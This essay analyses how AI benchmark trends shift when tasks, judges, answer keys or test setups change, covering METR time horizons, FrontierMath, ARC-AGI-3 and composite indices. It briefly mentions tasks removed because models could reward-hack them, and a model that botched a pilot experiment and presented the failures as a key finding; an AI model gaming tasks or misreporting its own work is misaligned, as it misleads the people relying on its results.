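With the success rate fixed at 50%, estimates of the doubling time are fairly stable. ErnestScribbler's variations all changed the estimate by less than 10%. Moss used a different statistical model and only the AI models in METR's enlarged 2026 dataset, and got 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own figure for those models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either.

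This stability comes partly from the wide range of METR's task lengths, which vary by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but became gradually too long, until the longest were overstated by a factor of two, the true range would be 12.3 doublings. The doubling time over the whole period would then be only about 8% longer.

Errors in the measured times distort the trend much more over a shorter period. If the times at the upper end were twice as long as they should be, the doubling time in the nine months after METR's original paper would be 5.7 months instead of 3.5. METR acknowledges this possibility and credits the researcher Tom Cunningham with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

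The data also do not show whether growth is speeding up. Moss found that four types of trend, including steady doubling, accelerating growth and growth that eventually levels off, fitted the existing results about equally well. The doubling time is therefore reasonably reliable as an average for the past few years, but less reliable as an estimate of the current rate.

All these estimates of the doubling time assume that errors in the human completion times do not change much with task length. The evidence for this is weakest at the task lengths where recent models' time horizons fall. In its January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

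Overestimating how long the long tasks take would make progress look too fast. If more skilled people worked on the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test, progress would look too slow, because their times would be shorter than a typical professional's.

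## Trends before and after a change of tasks, graders or rubrics

Organisations that run benchmarks replace tasks, judges and answer keys every few months. Each revision is a natural experiment because some models have scores under both the old and new rules. Those models have not changed, so any difference in their scores comes from the change in measurement or from random variation between runs.

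Suppose an earlier model answers 70% of a benchmark's items correctly and a later one answers 80%. The old judge rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, while the new judge makes each kind of mistake only 2% of the time. The formula for an imperfect grader then gives these scores:

| Judge | Earlier model | Later model | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge for both | 64.5% | 73.0% | 8.5 points |
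| New judge for both | 69.2% | 78.8% | 9.6 points |
| Each model scored by the judge of its day | 64.5% | 78.8% | 14.3 points |

The true gain is 10 points, and using either judge for both models gives a result close to that. Switching judges between the two models adds 4.7 points to the measured gain, because the new judge scores the earlier model that much higher than the old judge does.

If the old judge was too lenient, switching judges hides progress instead. If it had accepted 30% of wrong answers, the earlier model would have scored 72% and the measured gain would have been only 6.8 points.

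### METR's change of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that models could easily reward-hack, and errors in the scoring. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, including these seven:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
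|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

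The estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newest rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new set better overall. The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1.

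The new doubling time of 131 days falls just inside TH1's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR cautions against taking much reassurance from this, because the interval estimates how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 170 original tasks stayed in the set, 53 of them with changes. Two estimates that share so many tasks should agree more closely than two independent ones.

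METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and it tested the effect of this change separately. On the new tasks, the switch barely affected the three models it tried. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 to 6.0. Some of that is probably random variation between runs, so a change in one model's horizon is weak evidence about the tasks.

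METR's trend since 2019 combines TH1 estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with TH1.1 estimates for later models, because METR had not re-run the three oldest. Its doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. But combining the estimates has the same flaw as scoring each model with the judge used at the time. If the three old estimates would also have halved under TH1.1, as GPT-4's roughly did, the trend would include about one more doubling than the current 12 or 13, and its doubling time would be about 7% shorter.

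In TH1, time horizons since 2024 already doubled every 109 days, or grew tenfold a year, and the revision raised that to about seventeenfold. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, presents the revision as confirmation that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, not 3.3-fold as the original trend implied. Most of this apparent speed-up came from looking only at recent models, which was possible with the old data. The post acknowledges that METR's choice of tasks could be responsible for the faster pace.

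### A correction to the fitting code

The penalty on steep curves that METR removed in March 2026 had distorted the trend by making time horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. The penalty made the fitted curves shallower, but they still had to match each model's overall pass rate. The curve for a strong model, which passes most tasks, therefore fell to 50% at too long a task length, while the curve for a weak model fell to 50% at too short a one. METR found this pattern, with larger effects on recent models than on early ones.

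The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. That drop is roughly a quarter of a doubling, or a little over three weeks of progress at a pace of one doubling every 89 days. That pace was calculated before the correction, so it was probably slightly too fast.

METR had saved every pass and fail, so it could recalculate the horizons without running any model again.

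### New judges and corrected answer keys

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced GPT-4o and two other older models with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge on three of the benchmarks in its Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Luna had agreed well with human judgement in the firm's tests. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, usually upwards, and the largest rise was 2.7 points.

Scores on the three benchmarks may have risen more than the index, because the index also includes benchmarks whose judges stayed the same. For example, if the three made up a quarter of the index, a one-point rise in the index would mean an average rise of four points on them. The update also corrected the grading of a fourth benchmark, so the new judge did not cause the whole change. The rise suggests that the old judges had rejected some correct answers, although a more lenient new judge would also raise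 scores.

The type of error in a benchmark determines whether old scores can be corrected without running the models again. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, staff found faults in two of the hardest problems in January 2026. On one, the grader was wrong, so they re-graded the saved answers, and four versions of GPT-5.2 and one of GPT-5 received credit. On the other, the question was wrong, so they ran the corrected problem again on every model that had scored above 10%, and two solved it. Each problem was worth about two points.

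Skipping the weaker models saved money and probably made little difference, since they were unlikely to solve the problem. A similar shortcut may have mattered more in November 2025, when Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text models could use per problem tenfold because more models were reaching it. Epoch AI re-ran only some recent, strong models. Keeping older scores from the lower limit could make progress look too steep, although weak models may not have gained much from the higher one.

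The June 2026 overhaul was much larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed problems across all tiers. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, so for that month the published scores included results on problems that Epoch AI already distrusted. Scores rose after the corrections and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's summary, which is reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI filled in new scores only for selected models, so the corrected trend has fewer points than the old one.

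### One model, two test setups

A benchmark's puzzles and scoring can stay the same while the test conditions change. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Another setup, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations.

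GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). It scored 100% on the adapted setup, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

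The standard setup shows a gain of 7.6 points between the two models, and the adapted one shows almost none because it was already saturated. A chart that took the older model's standard score and the newer model's adapted score would show a gain of 37 points. A chart that took the older model's adapted score and the newer model's standard score would show a fall of 30 points.

OpenAI had drawn attention to the difference in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later found a large gap too.

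ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each one. It argues that the standard setup compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. The adapted score is probably the better guide to what users get. Either score can be used to track a trend as long as every point uses the same one.

Running both setups is expensive. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each, and the twelve runs on its semi-private games cost about $360,000.

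### Re-scoring and re-running old models

When only the grader has changed, the cheapest way to repair a trend is to have the new grader re-score the old answers, which produces the like-for-like comparison in the worked example. This only works if somebody kept the old answers, and it costs far more when the graders are people, because experts have to read every answer again.

When the tasks change, evaluators have to test the old models on the new tasks. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, according to its time-horizon page. At one to two weeks per model, re-running all 33 TH1 models one after another would have taken at least 33 to 66 weeks. Some models were no longer available. METR had tested two of these, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew the models, but had to use its old software.

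### Linking through common models

Linking needs fewer runs. The evaluator tests a few models on both versions, works out how old scores convert to new ones, and applies that conversion to the rest. In the worked example, a new score is always 1.13 times the old score minus 3.6 points, so a model that scored 56% with the old judge would get 59.6% with the new one without having its answers graded again.

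Real conversions are less tidy. Artificial Analysis revised its index in June 2026. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* records the scores from nine days before the revision, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the new ones.

| Model | 7 June | 16 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
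| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Linking the versions through the top two models would mean subtracting about five points from every old score, which would leave the other three models between 2 and 7 points too high. A straight line fitted to all five does better but is off by about three points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two sources may also have used different settings for some models, which would add to the scatter. A link therefore needs models of very different ability that were scored on both versions, preferably from several companies.

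Leaving out the link would be worse. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, which looks like a gain of less than two points over the 61.4 that Opus 4.8 had in early June. But Opus 4.8's revised score was 56, so the gain was about seven points. The index had changed even more in January, when the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, according to VentureBeat.

Linking old scores to new ones fails when a grader treats models differently. On PHYBench, the 20-point gap between two models disappeared after the physics audit, and no one could have predicted this from the old scores alone.

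### Frozen judges

An evaluator can keep scores comparable over time by never changing the judge. Artificial Analysis still uses GPT-4.1 to grade HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, although it uses much newer models elsewhere. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects, it splits the grading among three judges but always gives a particular rubric check to the same judge. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later do not change older results.

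Keeping the same judge makes scores comparable over time, but it also keeps the old limit on how high a model can score. In the worked example, that limit is 90% with the old judge and 98% with the new one.

AA-Briefcase has a different kind of fixed limit, because Artificial Analysis converts ratings into index points with the formula (rating − 500) / 2000 and caps the result at 1. Ratings above 2,500 therefore earn no extra points. The firm says it may update these reference values as models improve. Higher ratings would then earn points again, but the new scores would not be comparable with older ones.

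A frozen judge's error rate can still change. Newer models may write correct answers in forms that an old judge can't follow, as happened when Omni-Judge graded Gemini 3 Pro. Companies also retire old models, so an evaluator who depends on one may have to switch judges at short notice. Using a judge with downloadable weights removes that risk, but its error rate can still change as the models it grades change.

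Keeping an index stable can also delay repairs. Artificial Analysis (2026) acknowledges that it held back updates to keep its index steady while companies released major models. When it revised the index in September, it dropped GPQA as saturated, corrected faulty answer keys on another benchmark, and stopped failing correct code for running slowly. It also added two benchmarks in the same release, so the change in the overall score doesn't isolate the effect of the repairs.

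### Version labels

Labelling scores by version takes very little work. METR shows TH1 and TH1.1 separately and dates each change, and it will need to do the same for the longer TH2 tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. Epoch AI numbers its versions and keeps the old FrontierMath scores on a page marked "old". The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who republishes Artificial Analysis scores, stores the date of each copy, and his software checks the index version before updating.

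Each new label also starts a new, shorter trend line, and people often drop the label when they quote a score. The summary at the top of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement gives 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the corrected problems or the adapted setup.

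## Results on checkable work compared with work that needs judgement

Most of the long trend lines in AI come from checkable work. They represent AI progress in general only if models improve at about the same rate on work that an informed person has to assess, and there are two reasons to doubt that they do.

Evaluators choose tasks they can score. Even when METR took programming issues from real projects for its 2025 comparison of tests and human review, it kept only those whose original authors had written tests. Such issues may be more clearly defined than most programming work.

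Developers also train models on tasks they can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A program that checks answers can supply those rewards easily. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If models therefore improve faster on checkable work, the trend measured on that work will overstate their progress on everything else.

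Checkable tasks that developers have not trained on can help separate the two reasons. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Progress had not clearly sped up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models take without external tools. Recent training has not focused on this setup, so the result fits the training explanation. However, Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

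### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared software tests with human review of the same code. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per issue. The agent never saw the tests.

The agent's code passed all the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that the project could not merge any of them into its code without substantial extra work.

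Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had faulty documentation, and one did not do what the issue asked. The sample is tiny, though. Even if half of all test-passing code were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four was.

The zero also makes the code look less useful than it was. METR estimated that a person could fix the four submissions in an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work took. A pass-or-fail score does not count the time saved.

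METR (2026) then ran a larger comparison with maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project merges. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

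The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR treated the shortfall as noise in their decisions and divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got 50%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the rate of rejecting good changes (r) at 32% and the rate of accepting bad ones (f) at zero. If the maintainers also accepted 10% of bad changes, that model's corrected rate would be 41%.

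The corrected acceptance rate averaged 24 points below the test score. The raw gap was 35 points, so about a third of it came from maintainers being strict with everyone's code. The correction may be too small, because maintainers could have recognised some of the human changes and approved them for that reason. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the remaining 24 points.

Whether acceptance rates also rose more slowly than test scores is much less clear.

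| Data used | Average gap | How much faster test scores rose (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 points | 9.6 points a year (5.5) |
| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 points | 15.5 points a year (4.6) |
| Only models that led at release, corrected | 20.6 points | 4.1 points a year (12.1) |
| Only the scikit-learn project, corrected | 18.3 points | −12.1 points a year (10.0) |
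| Only the Sphinx project, corrected | 23.3 points | 21.4 points a year (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but the difference in growth is small among the leading models and reverses on scikit-learn. METR calls the difference only weak evidence of slower growth.

The gap in percentage points between test scores and acceptance rates would widen as scores rose even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing code. If that share were 58%, each extra point on the tests would add only 0.58 points to the acceptance rate. METR's figures imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and corrected acceptance by about 18, a ratio of roughly two thirds. They therefore give no evidence that the share of passing code that maintainers accept is shrinking.

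The share of code changes accepted for merging can also hide progress. It hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code had failed the tests.

METR assumed that the tests almost never reject good code. When maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests on 27 issues, they found valid code for only one. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because METR's sample covered only three projects, and maintainers who rejected a third of the human-written code that had already been merged will also reject some valid AI code.

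The models had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported on AI research tasks that rely heavily on judgement. In one, which involved designing evaluations, METR staff found none of the models' designs useful. But METR also rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America.

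Both results can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful to METR. A chart of useful designs would then show no progress, while a chart of designs that meet the bar would show models reaching it within a year. Neither label measures how large the improvement was. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same dataset as in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they can't settle the underlying question, such as whether utilitarianism is true. The dataset has 951 objections to short argumentative texts, with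 human ratings from 0 to 1 for qualities such as correctness and strength, plus an overall rating.

One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. An objector replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. Three human raters gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 accepted it and gave it 0.9 for strength.

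*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* proposes two ways to score a model. One checks whether the model ranks objections to the same text in the same order as a person. The other adds up the differences between the model's ratings and a reference person's, and *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives its weights:

loss = 0.5|Δ overall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δ clarity| + 0.1|Δ correctness| + 0.05|Δ dead weight| + 0.05|Δ single issue|

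Each Δ is the difference between the two ratings, and a lower loss is better. Centrality is how much the disputed point matters to the text, and dead weight is how much of the objection is irrelevant. If the reference person finds an objection very unclear, only the overall and clarity ratings count. Claude Opus 4 also gave the mistaken objection full marks for correctness, so its loss from strength and correctness alone was 0.28 out of a possible 1.

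The reference person is nearly always Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 objections. A model therefore scores well by agreeing with Cooper, and a model with better judgement than Cooper's would lose marks wherever they disagreed. The few other raters are mostly Cooper's co-authors, who discussed their largest disagreements. If METR's human baseline comes from these raters, it may be harder for a model to match than one from outside philosophers.

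Cooper and colleagues also describe a flaw that could raise scores. Most model-written objections are weak, while the long researcher-written ones are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising the writing style without following the argument. The human raters could also often tell when a model had written an objection, although the rating software hid the source.

### Epoch AI's own work

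Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In the first round, in October, graders used a rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They also scored similarly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 164 and 166 respectively (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

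A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that their successors were no longer level. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models in the trial met the employee standard on any task. In a data centre analysis, two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor.

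The trial covers few kinds of work, with five in the October round. If the November round had the same five and weighted them equally, a 17-point lead would require an 85-point advantage in one of them or smaller advantages in several. One odd grading decision is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, but a general preference among the graders for how one model writes or lays out its work could explain it, because that would affect every category.

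Another benchmark of professional work gave the opposite order in the same month. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Both rankings could be right, because Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI chose its own daily work. For the same reason, neither ranking reliably shows how models compare on work that needs judgement in general.

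Some of the failures at Epoch AI could be verified without relying on the graders' taste. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Anyone who checked the settings could confirm the mistake. By contrast, Hong and colleagues faulted a chart by Fable 5.1 for being too cluttered, a fair criticism that depends partly on Epoch AI's house style.

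Models that score 65% may be meeting the easier criteria, so the score doesn't show that they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that an employer would have rejected or sent back all of this work. Even Fable 5.2, which scored 82%, would therefore get zero if the work were graded pass or fail. A chart of tasks handed over to models would stay flat for a long time and then jump, while a chart of rubric scores would rise throughout.

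Epoch AI's way of updating the benchmark could also flatten its trend. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If five tasks average 65%, keeping a sixth that the model does perfectly would raise the average to 71%. Removing tasks as soon as models master them keeps the remaining tasks useful for comparing new models, but leaves the clearest progress out of the average.

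### Two readings of the gap

One interpretation, which Naam favours, is that checkable tasks overstate general progress. The 24-point gap on SWE-bench Verified supports this, because the maintainers judged human and AI code without knowing which was which, and the gap remained after METR adjusted for their strictness. The botched pilot experiment also supports it, because a model that answers research-level physics questions correctly but mistakes its own faulty setup for a discovery lacks something that answer keys do not measure.

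The evidence that models are worse at judgement-heavy work than at checkable work is stronger than the evidence that they improve at it more slowly. If models reach any given standard on judgement-heavy work a year after they reach it on checkable work, they improve at the same rate on both. Charts of checkable work would then be a year early for judgement-heavy work, but would still show the right rate of improvement.

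Judgement-heavy tasks may instead understate progress, because the graders' limits could hide much of a model's improvement. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes that their projects had actually merged, so a model as good as the original developers would have scored 68% without the correction. On the philosophy task, a perfect score requires agreeing with Cooper about everything. AI safety researchers comparing research proposals agreed only 53% of the time before discussion.

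This reading is strongest where calculations or experiments can show that an opinion is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, for example, specialists corrected their own answers to match the model's. *TasteVal* also used experiments to decide the result, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human experts.

Evidence that would favour the view that models lag behind includes:

- Graders who don't know who did the work accept expert human work far more often than the models' work.
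- Independent graders find the same faults in the models' work, and those faults turn out to matter when somebody uses it.
- More qualified graders leave the gap as wide as before.

If the graders' limits explain the low scores, expert human work should also score poorly when graders don't know who wrote it. Graders should disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the model, and the gap should shrink once they learn how the work turned out.

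METR's code review with human changes mixed in is the closest of these studies to the right design, and its results favour the view that models lag behind, at least for models up to late 2025. METR could check the evaluation-design task in a similar way, by building some of the rejected AI designs alongside some human ones and comparing what its researchers learn from each.

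## What composite indices include and leave out

Anyone who combines benchmarks into one number has to decide how much to count checkable work and judgement-heavy work. The Epoch Capabilities Index largely relies on a statistical model for this, while Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its Intelligence Index itself.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index now combines scores from 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and takes scores for the other 14 from AI companies' reports. The benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, science, general knowledge, games, computer use and office work.

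Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a form of item response theory that treats each benchmark as a single item:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch AI publishes. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as models improve. After fitting the formula to the scores, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

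Some benchmarks influence the index more than others, even though nobody sets the weights by hand. WeirdML and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model must gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML, so an ARC-AGI score gives a more precise estimate of the model's place on the index. For a model near 145.4, ARC-AGI counts roughly seven times as much as WeirdML, (0.21/0.08)², if the two benchmarks are equally noisy.

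By the same reasoning, doubling a benchmark's noise cuts its influence to a quarter. Scores are noisier when graders often disagree, so the method probably gives judgement-heavy benchmarks less influence even when Epoch AI includes them. A score of 95% has about a fifth of the influence of a score of 50%, so saturated benchmarks lose influence even if nobody removes them.

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known share of faulty problems, so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the original FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 are faulty, so a raw score of 45% becomes 79%. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, assuming no false accepts. It overshoots if models can solve some of the faulty problems, as GPT-5.6-Sol did on CritPt. If models could solve a third of the faulty FrontierMath problems, the corrected score should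 be 63%. Epoch AI does not correct scores on benchmarks whose error rates nobody has measured.

At least 40 of the 59 benchmarks have definite answers or use a program to check the result, according to their published designs. Language models judge open-ended work in a few others, such as Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark. In at least two, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work with a professional's. Because its method requires scores between 0 and 1, Epoch AI left out leaderboards with chess-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two websites.

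### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The second index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, with a quarter of the weight on each of four categories. Artificial Analysis lists these components for version 5.0.1, released in November 2026:

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | Panels of language-model judges |
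| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% | Program |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 5% | Language-model judge with a rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | Tests, plus a language-model judge with a rubric |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | Tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research workflows) | 15% | Tests |
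| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | Grading server with answer keys |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 15% | Language-model judge with answer keys |
| General | HLE-Diamond (a cleaned part of Humanity's Last Exam) | 10% | Language-model judge with answer keys |

Tests and answer-checking programs grade four components, which carry 40% of the weight. Language-model judges help grade the other five. On two of those, worth 25%, the judge only compares answers with a key. On the other three, worth 35%, it assesses open-ended work. People write the keys, tests and rubrics but do none of the routine grading.

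GDP.pdf's scoring magnifies small grading errors because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 13 (1,275 across 100 tasks). If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer had met, and these errors were independent, a perfect model would pass about 88% of its attempts. At 4%, it would pass about 59%, which would lower the index by about two points because the benchmark has a 5% weight.

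### What the choice of benchmarks does to the trend

Suppose that over a year scores rise by 10 points on checkable work and by 4 on judgement-heavy work. An index made only of checkable benchmarks would rise by 10 points, and one that weights the two equally would rise by 7. An index with the Artificial Analysis weights would rise by 7.9 if FrontierCode is counted as judgement-heavy.

The equal mix can be less accurate than the checkable index. If models had improved by 10 points on both kinds of work, but graders could recognise only 4 of those points on judgement-heavy work, the checkable index would be right and the mixed one too low. Adding judgement-heavy benchmarks makes an index more representative, but it can also make the index understate progress that graders fail to recognise.

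A single total also hides how much a model's scores vary by area. Sebastian Raschka's copy of the index lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0, the average of its scores for knowledge work (40.6), coding (18.9), science (13.0) and general ability (31.7). The total is of little use to a company choosing a model for office work.

Artificial Analysis says that its index may not suit every use. It measures speech, visual reasoning and languages other than English separately, and it publishes indexes for particular professions. It bases the weights in these indexes on how often each capability appears in the field's real tasks, so AA-Briefcase makes up 30% of the Finance & Accounting Index. This makes the mix more realistic, but any errors in AA-Briefcase's grading carry over into the index, and skills that no benchmark measures still get no weight.

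### How far one correction can move the total

When Ansari and colleagues published their physics audit in September 2026, CritPt made up 10% of the Artificial Analysis index. The audit raised GPT-5.6-Sol's CritPt score by 55.2 points, so using the corrected score would have raised the model's index total by about 5.5 points. That is more than the four-point lead over GPT-5.6-Sol that Artificial Analysis reported for the newer GPT-6 Astra in the same month.

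The 5.5-point gain in the index is near the top of the plausible range, because the audit dropped some problems and gave the model tools. If GPT-5.6-Sol had failed every problem that the auditors did not review, the gain would have been about 3.4 points.

Based on the scores that Ansari and colleagues report, Fable 5 would also have gained 5.0 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.7. The correction would have raised scores on the index much more than it changed the gaps between the leading models. Humanity's Last Exam had a 10% weight, so the 7 to 10 points that most models gained from the Alibaba team's corrections would have added another 0.7 to 1 point to their index scores.

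Artificial Analysis replaced both benchmarks in October. CritPt v2 corrects errors and unclear wording, and in November the firm regraded every model after the CritPt team improved the grading. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. A model that solves those 30 and half of the remaining 40 would score 71% on the full benchmark but 50% on the 40 problems in the index.

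Removing the easy problems helps distinguish strong models, but it also makes any remaining faulty problems a larger share of the test. Three faulty problems would be 4% of the full set and 7.5% of the subset. The repairs and the harder selection also entered the index together, so the scores don't show the effect of each change separately.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Averaging benchmarks has the same limit as adding judges to a panel: independent errors partly offset each other, but errors with a common cause don't. If n benchmarks each have a typical error of σ, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

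σ × √((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

The table uses a typical error of 6 points per benchmark.

| Number of benchmarks | Error if independent | Error if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 59 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.3 |

If errors on different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, going from nine benchmarks to 59 removes very little of the index's error. Adding benchmarks does not reduce a constant bias at all. If every grader rejected 10% of correct answers, a perfect model would average 90% no matter how many benchmarks the index contained.

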